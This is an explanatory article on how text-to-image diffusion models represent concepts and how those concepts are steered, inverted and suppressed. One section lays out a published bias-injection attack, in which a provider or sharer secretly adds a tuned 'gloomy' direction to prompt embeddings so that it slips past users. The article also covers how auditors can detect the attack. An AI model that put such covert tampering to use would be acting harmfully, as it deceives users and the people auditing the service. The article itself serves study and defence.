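# Concept manipulation in text-to-image models: steering, replacing, erasing and detecting what a model can depict

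## How a text-to-image model represents a concept

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image, whose trained weights anyone can download. Concept manipulation covers every technique for changing what such a model draws for some part of a prompt, such as making all its churches look medieval, drawing a cat where the prompt asks for a dog, or permanently removing one painter's style. An illustrator may want a character to look the same on every page, a company may want its model to stop producing nudity, and an attacker may want an ordinary word to produce harmful images. All three work on the same series of numbers, which the model computes to get from a word in the prompt to a patch of the picture.

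A concept is anything that a user can ask a model to depict, such as an object, a style, a person or an attribute. A class is a concept that names a category of object and that an image classifier, a network that assigns labels to pictures, can check. "Church" is a class, but its boundary is vague, since a cathedral, a roofless abbey and a chapel converted into flats might or might not count. How a classifier labels such cases depends on which labels it has. An ordinary object classifier has no label for "Van Gogh style", which is a mixture of brushwork, palette and favourite subjects, much of it shared by other painters. "A crowded street" is even harder to define because it names an arrangement. A developer who removes it has to decide whether the model should still draw empty streets, or crowds in a stadium. Anyone who changes a concept has to decide first what it includes, and much of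 what later counts as success or as collateral damage depends on that decision.

### From the prompt to the picture

When an early version of Stable Diffusion receives the prompt "a photo of a church", a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its index in a fixed dictionary. Each index picks out one row of a table, and that row of numbers is the token embedding. At this point, "church" has the same embedding in every prompt. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traces these steps for a near-identical prompt about a dog.

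The token embeddings then pass through the text encoder. In early Stable Diffusion this is the text half of CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The encoder's output is the prompt embedding, which always has 77 positions with one vector each. The five words of the church prompt fill five positions, a start marker and an end marker take two, and padding fills the other 70.

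The prompt embedding steers the denoiser, the network that turns noise into an image step by step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. For training, the developer takes the latent $x_0$ of a captioned image and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

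Here $t$ is the step, from 0 to $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from about 1 (a clean image) at $t=0$ to about 0 (pure noise) at $t=T$. Training then minimises the noise-prediction loss

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)-\epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights, $\epsilon_\theta$ for its estimate of the noise, $C$ for the prompt embedding of the caption, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images, captions, noise and steps. Nothing in this loss refers to churches. The weights come to link the word with spires and pointed windows only because the caption makes the noise on such pictures easier to predict.

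To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a part of the predicted noise at each step, often 50 times. The plain prediction tends to follow the prompt loosely, so nearly all such systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ is the embedding of an empty prompt, $w$ is the guidance scale, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the estimate that the software uses. The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. With $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, $w=1$ gives the model's ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the difference. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) used $w=7.5$. The same denoiser can make both predictions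 because developers blank out the captions of some training examples.

Text enters the denoiser through cross-attention. Let $\phi(x_t)$ hold the image features, one row per patch, and let $C$ hold one row per token. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=\phi(x_t)W_Q,\quad K=CW_K,\quad V=CW_V$$

with trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $d$ the length of each query and key vector. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Every patch therefore receives a weighted average of the 77 value vectors, and a patch where a steeple is forming may draw heavily on the one for "church". Self-attention layers, in which patches exchange information with one another, have more to do with layout, according to the studies that *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) reviews.

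The prompt influences the image mostly in the early steps of generation. Yi and colleagues found that the overall shape of an image settles in the first steps and texture follows. When they left the prompt out of the last 20 of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the images barely changed (their similarity to the originals was 0.996, where 1 is identical). Leaving it out of all 50 steps lowered the similarity to 0.539. Because shape settles early, an intervention that starts late will mostly alter texture.

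### Where the meaning of a word goes

When a prompt mentions a church, the vector at the position of "church" holds only a minor part of the concept. CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so each position takes in the positions before it but none after. The end marker and the padding therefore take in the whole prompt. CLIP's training also optimises only the vector at the end marker, so the vectors at the word positions are by-products.

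Yi and colleagues tested how much this matters by exchanging end markers between 3,000 pairs of prompts. The padding moved too, because in their model it consists of repeated end markers. The picture usually matched the prompt that the end markers came from. For the pair "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", the object came from the end markers, though a colour from the words could still appear. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) blanked everything except the single end marker in Stable Diffusion 2, and the score for how well the image matched the prompt fell only from 0.33 to 0.31. Yu and colleagues found that masking any one word's vector left the overall content in place, so blanking the vector at "church" would probably still produce a church.

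Studies disagree on how much the padding contributes. Toker and colleagues replaced the padding vectors with ones encoded without a prompt and found almost no loss in models with a frozen text encoder, including Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found the opposite for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took 458 prompts for which the model reproduces a training image almost exactly, set groups of vectors to zero, and used a copy-detection score to compare the new picture with the old one. The score was 0.42 when they zeroed all the word vectors, close to the 0.5 that counts as a copy, but 0.07 when they zeroed the padding, which produced an entirely different picture.

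Differences in padding explain most of the conflict. Version 1.4 pads with copies of the end marker, while version 2.1, as Kim and No note, pads with a neutral token. Kim and No also deliberately used unusual prompts. In a short prompt, removing the padding zeroes out most of the 77 vectors, which may disturb the denoiser for reasons that have little to do with meaning. It is safer to conclude that padding can carry a concept, but that whether it does depends on the model.

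*Multi-Concept T2I-Zero* (Tunanyan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small experiment to separate the role of the token embedding from that of the prompt embedding. When a prompt asks for a cat and a dog, one animal often crowds out the other. Swapping the two token embeddings before the text encoder reversed which animal dominated, but swapping the two output vectors after the encoder changed nothing, because the encoder had already set the imbalance. With another prompt, the word "pot" received hardly any attention, but a pot still appeared in the picture because the padding had supplied it.

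Other text encoders spread meaning differently. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with FLUX, whose primary text encoder, T5, lets each token draw on the words before and after it. They generated images from one token's output vector at a time and used a vision-language model to judge whether the intended thing appeared. In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough to produce the whole expression: "lic" alone gave a pelican, and "Gate" alone gave San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Meaning also leaked between expressions in 11% of 15,950 pairs. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a billiard table, and a zebra standing near a bus station became a zebra crossing. The 11% is approximate, because the model's judgments matched those of human annotators in only 81% of the leakage cases they checked. Re-encoding the affected phrase without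 its context and putting that vector back into the prompt's encoding cut misreadings in FLUX-dev from 79% to 20%, on prompts the team had chosen because they went wrong.

### Concepts inside the attention layers

The denoiser's weights don't keep concepts in separate places either. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examined the part of cross-attention that translates text into visual features. A cross-attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and in each head this translation is one fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, the product of the value matrix and an output matrix. A singular value decomposition splits it into simple components:

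$$W_{OV}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component responds to one direction $u_i$ in the text embedding and writes one direction $v_i$ into the image features with strength $\sigma_i$. To find the components that matter for Van Gogh's style, the team averaged the token vectors of "a mountain in Van Gogh style", subtracted the average for "a mountain", and measured how strongly each component responded to the difference. The top-ranked components across all heads form the concept's subspace.

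Removing 15 to 20% of the components took the concept out of the picture, and removing more than 30% could damage the whole picture. Images made from the style components alone showed brushwork without a scene, while those made from the nudity components showed complete human figures. Bae and colleagues then tested removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that other researchers had collected to elicit nudity. The share of images that set off a nudity detector fell from 25% to 4% on one collection and from 98% to 41% on the hardest.

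This is good causal evidence that the subspaces carry the concept. However, they are not very compact, because they include a fifth of all components and two in five of the hardest prompts still produced the concept. The sets of components for Van Gogh and Monet also overlap, so the boundary between the two styles is vague in the weights as well as in language, and removing one painter's style will probably affect the other's.

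Diffusion transformers, the newer type of denoiser, are stacks of similar blocks. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested how many of these blocks a concept occupies. They gave selected blocks a neutral prompt ("a character" instead of "the Batman") and gave the rest the full prompt. In the model PixArt-α, four blocks were enough for about 80% of the artists they tried, but Picasso needed six to eight and Van Gogh about twelve. In FLUX, animals were spread more widely than celebrities, landmarks or copyrighted characters. A method that works for one concept may therefore fail for a similar one at the same settings.

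These studies rely on interventions, which strengthens their evidence because attention weights alone can mislead. Yi and colleagues found that the start marker drew more than 0.9 of the attention, although by construction it contains nothing about the prompt. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concentrations in newer models. In FLUX.1 they occur near the boundary between text and image tokens and at the corners of the picture, and in Infinity-2B they occur on the first token.

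### How newer models take in text

FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image have no separate cross-attention. They join text tokens and image patches into one sequence and run joint attention over all of it:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{txt};Q_{img}]\,[K_{txt};K_{img}]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

*What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) notes that the part of $A$ linking image queries to text keys serves the same function as cross-attention in earlier models. But every block now updates the text vectors too, so padding that carried no information when it left the text encoder can acquire some. When Toker and colleagues kept only the padding positions active inside FLUX, the resulting image had a similarity of 0.72 to the normal image, compared with 0.46 for a blank prompt. *Generative Models* (2026) describes a second route for text in Stable Diffusion 3, where a pooled summary of the whole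 prompt adjusts every block alongside the token-by-token sequence. Editing only the sequence leaves that summary unchanged.

Newer text-to-image models use full language models as text encoders. *SeFi-Image* (2026) joins the internal states of several layers of Qwen3-VL, much as FLUX.2 does with its own encoder. *Lens* (2026) uses a language model with 20 billion parameters and reports that training on English captions alone still gives a model that follows prompts in other languages. Anyone changing the concept "church" in such a model therefore also has to consider prompts that use "Kirche" or "église".

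Autoregressive image models drop the denoiser altogether. They represent a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary and predict them in order, with the loss that language models use, as *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) sets out:

$$L=-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $x_{<i}$ all the tokens before it. Designs differ in where the text goes. *OmniGen-AR* (2026) runs words and image tokens through one transformer, while *UniGen-AR* (2026), which extends a model named Infinity, keeps cross-attention and predicts the image from coarse to fine, one resolution at a time.

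Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, looked for concepts in Infinity, an autoregressive model, and had to search layers, resolutions and positions together. Giving a neutral prompt to the top 5% of these locations cut nudity detections from 211 to 55 but also made ordinary images noticeably worse. Most research in this field still concerns diffusion models. Nvidia released the weights of an autoregressive image generator in November 2026, but Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, notes that most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models.

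### Where a change can be made, and by whom

Since a concept runs through the whole chain, there are several places to change it, and each calls for a different kind of access.

| Place | Access needed | Reach of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to put images and captions where a developer will collect them; no access to the model | Every model trained on that data |
| Token embedding | The model's weights, to compute a new vector, and the ability to load it | Every prompt with that token, in that copy |
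| Prompt embedding | Control of the software between text encoder and denoiser | One image at a time |
| Activations (the denoiser's intermediate values) | Control of the software inside the denoiser, at each step | One image at a time |
| Weights | The weight file, plus computing time for training or for a direct formula | Every prompt, in that copy |

A customer of a hosted service controls only the prompt text. Someone who has downloaded open weights controls everything in the table, including any safeguard the developer built in, except the original training data.

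Many changes to weights travel as adapters. Methods for teaching a model a new subject differ in what they alter: Tunanyan and colleagues list one that learns only a token embedding, one that retrains the attention layers and one that retrains the whole denoiser. An adapter of the usual kind, a LoRA (for low-rank adaptation), leaves the base model's weights alone and stores a small correction to some of its matrices:

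$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$, and the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and a rank of 8, the correction takes 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. The file is small enough to share, but it does nothing without the base model. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction when the user loads it. As Toker and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ on an adapter that fits a language model to image generation, fewer padding positions carried content, so an adapter can change which positions carry content as well as what the model draws.

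### Two measures and how they mislead

Classifier accuracy is the simpler of the two usual measures. The experimenter generates perhaps 500 images for "a photo of a church" and reports the share that a classifier labels as a church. That share should be near zero after a successful erasure, but it is also near zero if the model is broken. Jiang and colleagues compared several methods for removing nudity from Infinity. The lowest detector count by far, 25 against 211 for the untouched model, came from CAT, a method whose images no longer matched their prompts at all. Detector counts therefore need a second test on unrelated prompts. Classifiers can also measure only concepts they have labels for, which excludes most styles and scenes such as a crowded street.

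CLIP score can be used for any concept that can be put into words. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text, which some papers multiply by 100. Its usable range is narrow. In Yi and colleagues' tests, normal images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 31.0 against their captions, and images made with no prompt still scored 16.7. CAT's images scored 13. Many different images can also fit the same caption, so the score may change little even when the image changes a lot. When Kim and No zeroed the padding and got an entirely different image, the score fell only from 0.32 to 0.29. Zarei and colleagues consider CLIP score less reliable for artistic style and use a measure designed for style instead. The score is also somewhat circular for early Stable Diffusion, which takes its prompt embedding from CLIP, so a quirk in CLIP's text encoder can affect both the image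 and its score.

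## Steering a concept by changing an embedding

Steering means moving an embedding, or an activation inside the model, in a chosen direction so that the picture changes. A user who wants churches to look older could also reword the prompt or retrain the model. Rewording is coarse because each wording gives only one prompt embedding, and *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) points out that language has no graded series of descriptions from "person" to "old person". Retraining changes the weights, so it can also affect unrelated prompts. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and can use embeddings that lie between those of different wordings.

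The technique depends on the denoiser turning altered embeddings into sensible pictures. Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023), in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, found that small changes to a prompt embedding change the image's content and style only slightly, but that Stable Diffusion produced corrupted images or artefacts when the embedding's length fell outside its usual range. Large changes to the embedding can also alter the picture abruptly partway through, so steering is most predictable when the changes are small.

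The direction can come from example pictures, from a score computed on the image, or from pairs of prompts.

### Textual inversion

Most people could not describe their own cat precisely enough for a model to draw that particular animal. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion, which learns a token embedding from three to five photographs instead. The software adds a made-up word, $S_*$, to the model's dictionary and gives it the token embedding of a rough description such as "cat" as a starting point. It then adds noise to one of the photographs and runs the denoiser with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of $S_*$". The error in the predicted noise determines how to adjust the new embedding. After thousands of repetitions with different photographs, noise and neutral prompts, the software arrives at

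$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C(v))\rVert^2\right]$$

where $v$ is the token embedding of $S_*$ and $C(v)$ is the prompt embedding of a neutral prompt that contains it. This is the ordinary training loss, except that the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only $v$ changes. The user can then write "an oil painting of $S_*$" as if $S_*$ were any other word.

Gal and colleagues measured how closely the new images resembled the photographs and how well they followed new prompts, such as one that puts the object on the moon. By CLIP similarity, images from one learned word were about as close to the photographs as the photographs were to one another. But CLIP is not very sensitive to exact shape, and the method often captured an object's general character while missing its precise form. Human-written captions did worse on both measures. Using two or three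 learned words for one object did not clearly improve likeness, and the images followed new prompts less well. Across all variants, embeddings that stayed near those of real words were easier to use in new scenes but lost detail. A user study with 1,200 responses showed the same trade-off.

*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this trade-off to the length of the learned vector. Token embeddings in the original vocabulary have a length of about 0.4, while learned ones often exceed 20. The extra length adds little meaning, because meaning lies mostly in the direction. The nearest neighbours of "apple" by angle include "apples", "fruit" and "peach", but the nearest by Euclidean distance are unrelated fragments.

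The extra length causes problems in the text encoder, where each layer adds a correction of limited size to the vector. A correction that would noticeably turn a short vector hardly turns a long one. Kim and colleagues found that a layer turned ordinary learned embeddings by 21 degrees on average, compared with 34 degrees for embeddings of normal length. The extra length also makes the signal that marks the word's position in the sentence relatively weak. As a result, the learned word's vector picks up little information from the rest of the prompt, and a request for a painting of a particular dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat.

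Their remedy fixes the embedding's length at the vocabulary's average and learns only its direction. In SDXL, the score for matching the prompt rose from 0.29 to 0.52, but likeness to the subject fell from 0.56 to 0.45. In two sizes of SANA 1.5, which uses a language model as its text encoder, prompt matching improved with almost no loss of likeness. Shortening an embedding after training worked much less well, cutting likeness in SDXL to 0.24. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) had reported that learned embeddings fall outside the usual range and combine poorly with other concepts. Its remedy pulls them towards familiar related words, such as "cat" and "pet" for a particular cat.

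### Following a score back to the embedding

Deckers and colleagues start from a finished prompt embedding $C$ instead of a single word. The software generates an image $G(C)$, computes a score $m$ on it, and works backwards through the denoiser to find out how each number in $C$ affects the score. It then shifts the whole embedding slightly:

$$C\leftarrow C-\eta\,\nabla_C\,m(G(C))$$

Here $\nabla_C$ is the gradient with respect to the prompt embedding, and $\eta$ is a small step size. A lower $m$ is better; for a score where higher is better, the sign is reversed. The prompt text and the weights stay the same. Deckers and colleagues tried scores for blur and sharpness, and an aesthetic score from a model trained on 176,000 human ratings.

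To test whether the improvement carried over to other images, Deckers and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score of one prompt for a single starting noise, then used the changed embedding with 65 different starting noises. The score rose for these as well, although a test on one prompt can't establish how general this is. Optimising the blur and sharpness scores for too long produced artefacts, and optimising the aesthetic score for too long could produce a high-scoring image that no longer fitted the prompt. Deckers and colleagues therefore let the user decide when to stop.

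They also built an interface in which users chose among five variations of an image, and these choices replaced the computed score. Six of eight participants preferred the result to the one they got by rewording prompts. This is only weak evidence because there were so few participants, and the ratings seemed to change when the team used a different starting noise.

Schwartz, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used an image classifier as the source of the score. A prompt for a "tiger cat" (a kind of striped cat) may give a tiger, and one for an "iron" may give a lump of metal. Their method puts a new token $S_c$ in front of the class name, as in "a photo of a $S_c$ tiger cat", and adjusts only that token's embedding $v_c$:

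$$\min_{v_c}\ -\log p(c\mid G(v_c))$$

where $p(c\mid G(v_c))$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the intended class $c$ for the generated image. The software generates a few images, classifies them, and passes the error back to the token. To save memory it sends the error back through only the last denoising step. The method needs no example photographs, because the classifier already holds information from all the pictures in its training set.

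For 200 bird species, the share of images that a bird classifier labelled correctly rose from 39.7% to 57.9%. For the broader classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it rose from 70.5% to 74.5%. These figures are somewhat circular, because a classifier used to guide image generation will tend to score the resulting images well. Schwartz and colleagues therefore also graded images of 179 of the bird species with a classifier trained on different data, and the gain shrank to 4.3 percentage points (28.5% to 32.8%).

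A second check gives better evidence that the tokens add real features of the birds. The team trained new classifiers on nine real photographs per species plus 100 generated images and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy was 76.3% with steered images and 68.3% with unsteered ones, compared with 35.1% with the real photographs alone.

Steering with a classifier can also add things that often accompany a class in the classifier's training photographs, because the steered concept is the classifier's version of the class. The token for "American lobster" produced a lobster on a plate, and 55% of the 100 training photographs inspected showed the animal as food with a plate. The token for "horizontal bar" produced images full of gymnasts, who appeared in 95% of the inspected photographs.

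### Difference vectors

A difference vector gets its direction from prompts alone. To turn cats into dogs, *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) encodes many sentences about cats and many about dogs, and subtracts the average cat embedding from the average dog embedding. This takes about five seconds, and the directions proved more robust than those computed from single words. With $N$ matched pairs, where $p_i^+$ contains the concept and $p_i^-$ does not, the direction and its use are

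$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[E(p_i^+)-E(p_i^-)\right],\qquad C'=C+\alpha d$$

where $E$ is the text encoder and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ moves the image away from the concept, which is one way to block content during generation.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the concept were "medieval". "A medieval church on a hill" might have the embedding (0.9, 0.4) and "a church on a hill" (0.5, 0.3), a difference of (0.4, 0.1). With a lake instead of the hill, the embeddings might be (0.2, 0.8) and (-0.2, 0.9), a difference of (0.4, -0.1). Subtraction removes what the hill or the lake contributes equally to both prompts in a pair. The remaining 0.1 and -0.1 are side effects of adding "medieval" to those particular sentences, and they cancel when the two differences are averaged, which leaves (0.4, 0). Adding this vector to the embedding of a new church prompt,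 (0.1, 0.6), gives (0.5, 0.6). Adding half of it gives (0.3, 0.6), which produces a church that is only somewhat medieval.

Real side effects rarely cancel exactly. Averaging over more pairs shrinks side effects that vary randomly from pair to pair, but it preserves any that all point the same way. If both differences had been (0.4, 0.1), every steered image would have carried the extra 0.1. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* reports a case in which a direction meant to make a vehicle look more expensive also changed which way the car faced. It presents a slower method, which learns the direction by optimisation, as a more robust alternative.

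The user can also choose where in the prompt to add the vector. Adding it only at the position of "woman" changes mainly the woman and leaves the man beside her almost unchanged. In *DOS* (2025), adding the difference between "chocolate" and "bread" at the word "pretzel" covered the pretzel in chocolate. Adding the difference between "Arctic" and "desert" to the end marker and the pooled summary of the prompt put a camel in the snow. So the word positions still affect their own objects, even though the end marker carries much of the overall scene.

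### Adding a slant to every prompt

Steering can reduce or introduce bias. Gal and colleagues learned a new embedding for "doctor" from a small, diverse set of pictures, and the doctors generated with it varied more in apparent gender and ethnicity. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, showed how an attacker could secretly add a bias. The attacker could be someone who works for a model's developer, a company that runs a hosted service, or someone who shares an altered model for download. The user types a neutral prompt and gets a picture that matches it but looks a little gloomier, for example because a smile is missing or the background is darker.

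To find the direction, the team had GPT-4 write 200 neutral sentences about people in everyday scenes and then add negative adjectives to each. They allowed no other changes. Freer rewriting also altered the structure of the sentences, and the average difference then distorted the images. Even the clean average was too strong for some prompts and too weak for others, so a small network adjusts it:

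$$C'=C+s(C)\odot d$$

The network computes the scaling factors $s(C)$ from the user's prompt embedding, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. The network sits between the text encoder and the denoiser, so the attacker doesn't need to retrain either.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 neutral captions about people. LLaVA, a vision-language model, compared each altered image with the original from the same prompt and starting noise. In a separate study, 24 people each looked at 20 pairs of original and altered images and said which image in each pair was more likely to contain an implanted bias.

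| Change to the prompt | LLaVA: more negative | Similarity to original image (CLIP) | People who suspected the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 1.00 | not applicable |
| Negative adjectives in the text | 89.1% | 0.74 | 57.5% |
| Fixed difference vector | 82.2% | 0.81 | 47.5% |
| Difference vector with scaling network | 80.2% | 0.88 | 35.8% |

The scaling network made the attack slightly less successful but harder to spot. A positive slant succeeded in 83.7% of cases. In the first row, LLaVA compared each image with an identical copy, so the right answer was always "the same", but it gave a different answer for 21% of the pairs. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but this error rate is far too low to explain a rise from 14% to 80%.

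Results for other models are mixed. The negative slant reached 91% on MUSE, which doesn't use diffusion, and about 65% on FLUX-schnell. On SDXL with prompts about people, LLaVA labeled 35.1% of the altered images more negative and 33.4% more positive. It also labeled 46.9% of identical SDXL pairs more positive. A fault in LLaVA's comparison is a more likely explanation for this than Huang and colleagues' view that SDXL tends to produce cheerful pictures, because identical images can't differ in mood. With prompts about animals, the direction learned from people turned 96.4% of SDXL images negative.

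The study also tested two existing methods for removing bias. One removes the directions of particular biased words from the text embedding, and the attack still succeeded 78.2% of the time. The other, which changes the end marker, left the success rate at 79.6% and sharply reduced the images' match with the prompt, from 0.364 to 0.139. These results are weak evidence about defence in general, because the two methods target biases such as gender and neither was given any information about the injected direction.

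An ordinary user, who sees only one image, would probably not notice the tampering. Participants who saw the altered image and the original side by side suspected the altered one in 35.8% of cases and the original in 35.7%, and were unsure about the rest. However, when asked which image was more negative, 67.3% picked the altered one and 8.9% the original. People could therefore see the difference in mood but did not recognise it as tampering.

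How easily an auditor can detect an added vector depends on their access to the model. If they can download it, they can run a prompt through the published text encoder and compare the result with the embedding that reaches the denoiser. Any added vector would show up in this comparison because the rest of the calculation is fixed. If the model is hosted, the auditor sees only images and would have to look for an average shift in mood over many neutral prompts. A shift as large as the one in Stable Diffusion 2.1 should be visible in such an average, although the user study tested only individual pairs. Huang and colleagues also note that a provider could apply the slant only to selected internet addresses. An audit from a single location could miss this, so the auditor would need to send the same prompts from several places and accounts.

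### Does a learned embedding find a concept or add one?

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a learned embedding can only produce images the model could already generate. This is easy to accept for someone's cat, because the training data contained huge numbers of cats, but harder for an object that never appeared in the training data. Medical scans are nearly such a case, although training images collected from the web may well have included a few.

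Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, tried to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw chest X-rays with a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. They used five example X-rays with the condition and five without. The unmodified model drew black-and-white images of a chest, but a medical classifier was barely better than chance at separating images prompted with an effusion from those prompted without one (AUC 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Textual inversion raised the AUC to 0.74, but the classifier detected an effusion in only 24% of the images that should have had one. The best version of retraining the denoiser raised the AUC to 0.98 and the detection rate to 90%.

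De Wilde, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Medical diffusion on a budget*, got much better results while keeping the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.0 fixed. Plain prompts for prostate MRI scans produced highly unrealistic images. The team then learned 64 vectors per concept, instead of one, from 100 example scans for each class. They also retrained another image generator, StyleGAN3, on scans for comparison. A radiologist who compared 50 pairs of images without knowing their source preferred the Stable Diffusion image in 36 pairs.

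The generated scans also contained useful medical information. A cancer classifier trained on 2,000 of them and no real scans reached an AUC of 0.77 on real patients, close to the 0.78 reached by one trained on 200 real scans. When the team learned the embeddings from only ten scans per class, the AUC fell to 0.56.

The information about tumours must have come through the embeddings, because nothing else in the model changed. But the embeddings are 64 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 65,000 numbers in total, a quarter of the pixel count of a single scan at the size the team used. They can't store a hundred scans, so the denoiser must supply most of the edges, textures and shapes from what it learned on other pictures. In that sense, the embeddings add a name for the object and information about how to draw it by combining abilities the model already has.

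It is unclear how far changing an embedding can steer a model. The weaker X-ray result may reflect a limit of the fixed weights, or just the small number of examples and vectors. Deckers and colleagues found a limit with ordinary pictures when they optimised a whole prompt embedding to reproduce one image from any starting noise. The results came closer to the target image but lacked precision, especially for complex prompts. If no embedding gives an acceptable picture of an object, a developer has to change the weights instead of steering.

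An embedding can reconstruct images well without capturing the intended concept. *PROBE* (2026), which uses learned embeddings to test whether video models still contain erased concepts, warns that the optimisation may capture attributes that merely occur alongside the concept. For instance, an embedding learned from photographs of churches might represent graveyards and old stone walls.

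## Suppressing a concept during generation

Suppression keeps a concept out of a picture during generation without changing the model's weights. It works like steering, except that the software moves an embedding, an activation or the noise estimate away from the concept. A company might suppress nudity for all its customers, and an illustrator might suppress the glasses in one portrait. An attacker can use the same operation to remove something the user asked for. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) compared the embeddings of sentences with and without "a young man" to find the numbers that represent that phrase. Developers of safeguards use much the same comparison to find the direction for nudity or a copyrighted character.

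### Negative guidance

Stable Diffusion lets users type a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should leave out. Negative guidance uses it in place of the empty prompt in the formula for classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,N)+w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,N)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the embedding of the negative prompt. At the common setting $w=7.5$, the estimate equals 7.5 times the prediction for the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction for the negative prompt.

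A provider that wants a standing filter can keep ordinary guidance and subtract a separate term. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the formula for Safe Latent Diffusion, an early safeguard of this kind:

$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{safe}}=\hat\epsilon-\gamma\odot\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

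where $h$ is the embedding of a description of the unwanted content. The scaling factors $\gamma$ take effect only where the image is moving towards that content.

Negative guidance is unreliable. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 failing to leave out a pink elephant, even though the prompt said none could be seen and the negative prompt named it. Timing also matters. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) gives an example in which using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps added glasses to a picture that otherwise had none. The early negative prompt had shifted the denoiser's prediction for the ordinary prompt towards glasses.

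Negative guidance can also change parts of the picture that should stay the same. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, found that negative prompts often altered an image's structure and style. Kil and colleagues attribute the problem to using one broad description for a varied concept. They argue that a weak correction then leaves the content in, while a strong one damages harmless features. In their tests, raising Safe Latent Diffusion from its weakest to its strongest setting made its images for ordinary captions differ more from the unmodified model's (FID, which measures the difference between two sets of images, rose from 11 to 18). On one set of 79 prompts designed to elicit nudity, 73% of images showed full nudity at the weakest setting, compared with 51% with no safeguard.

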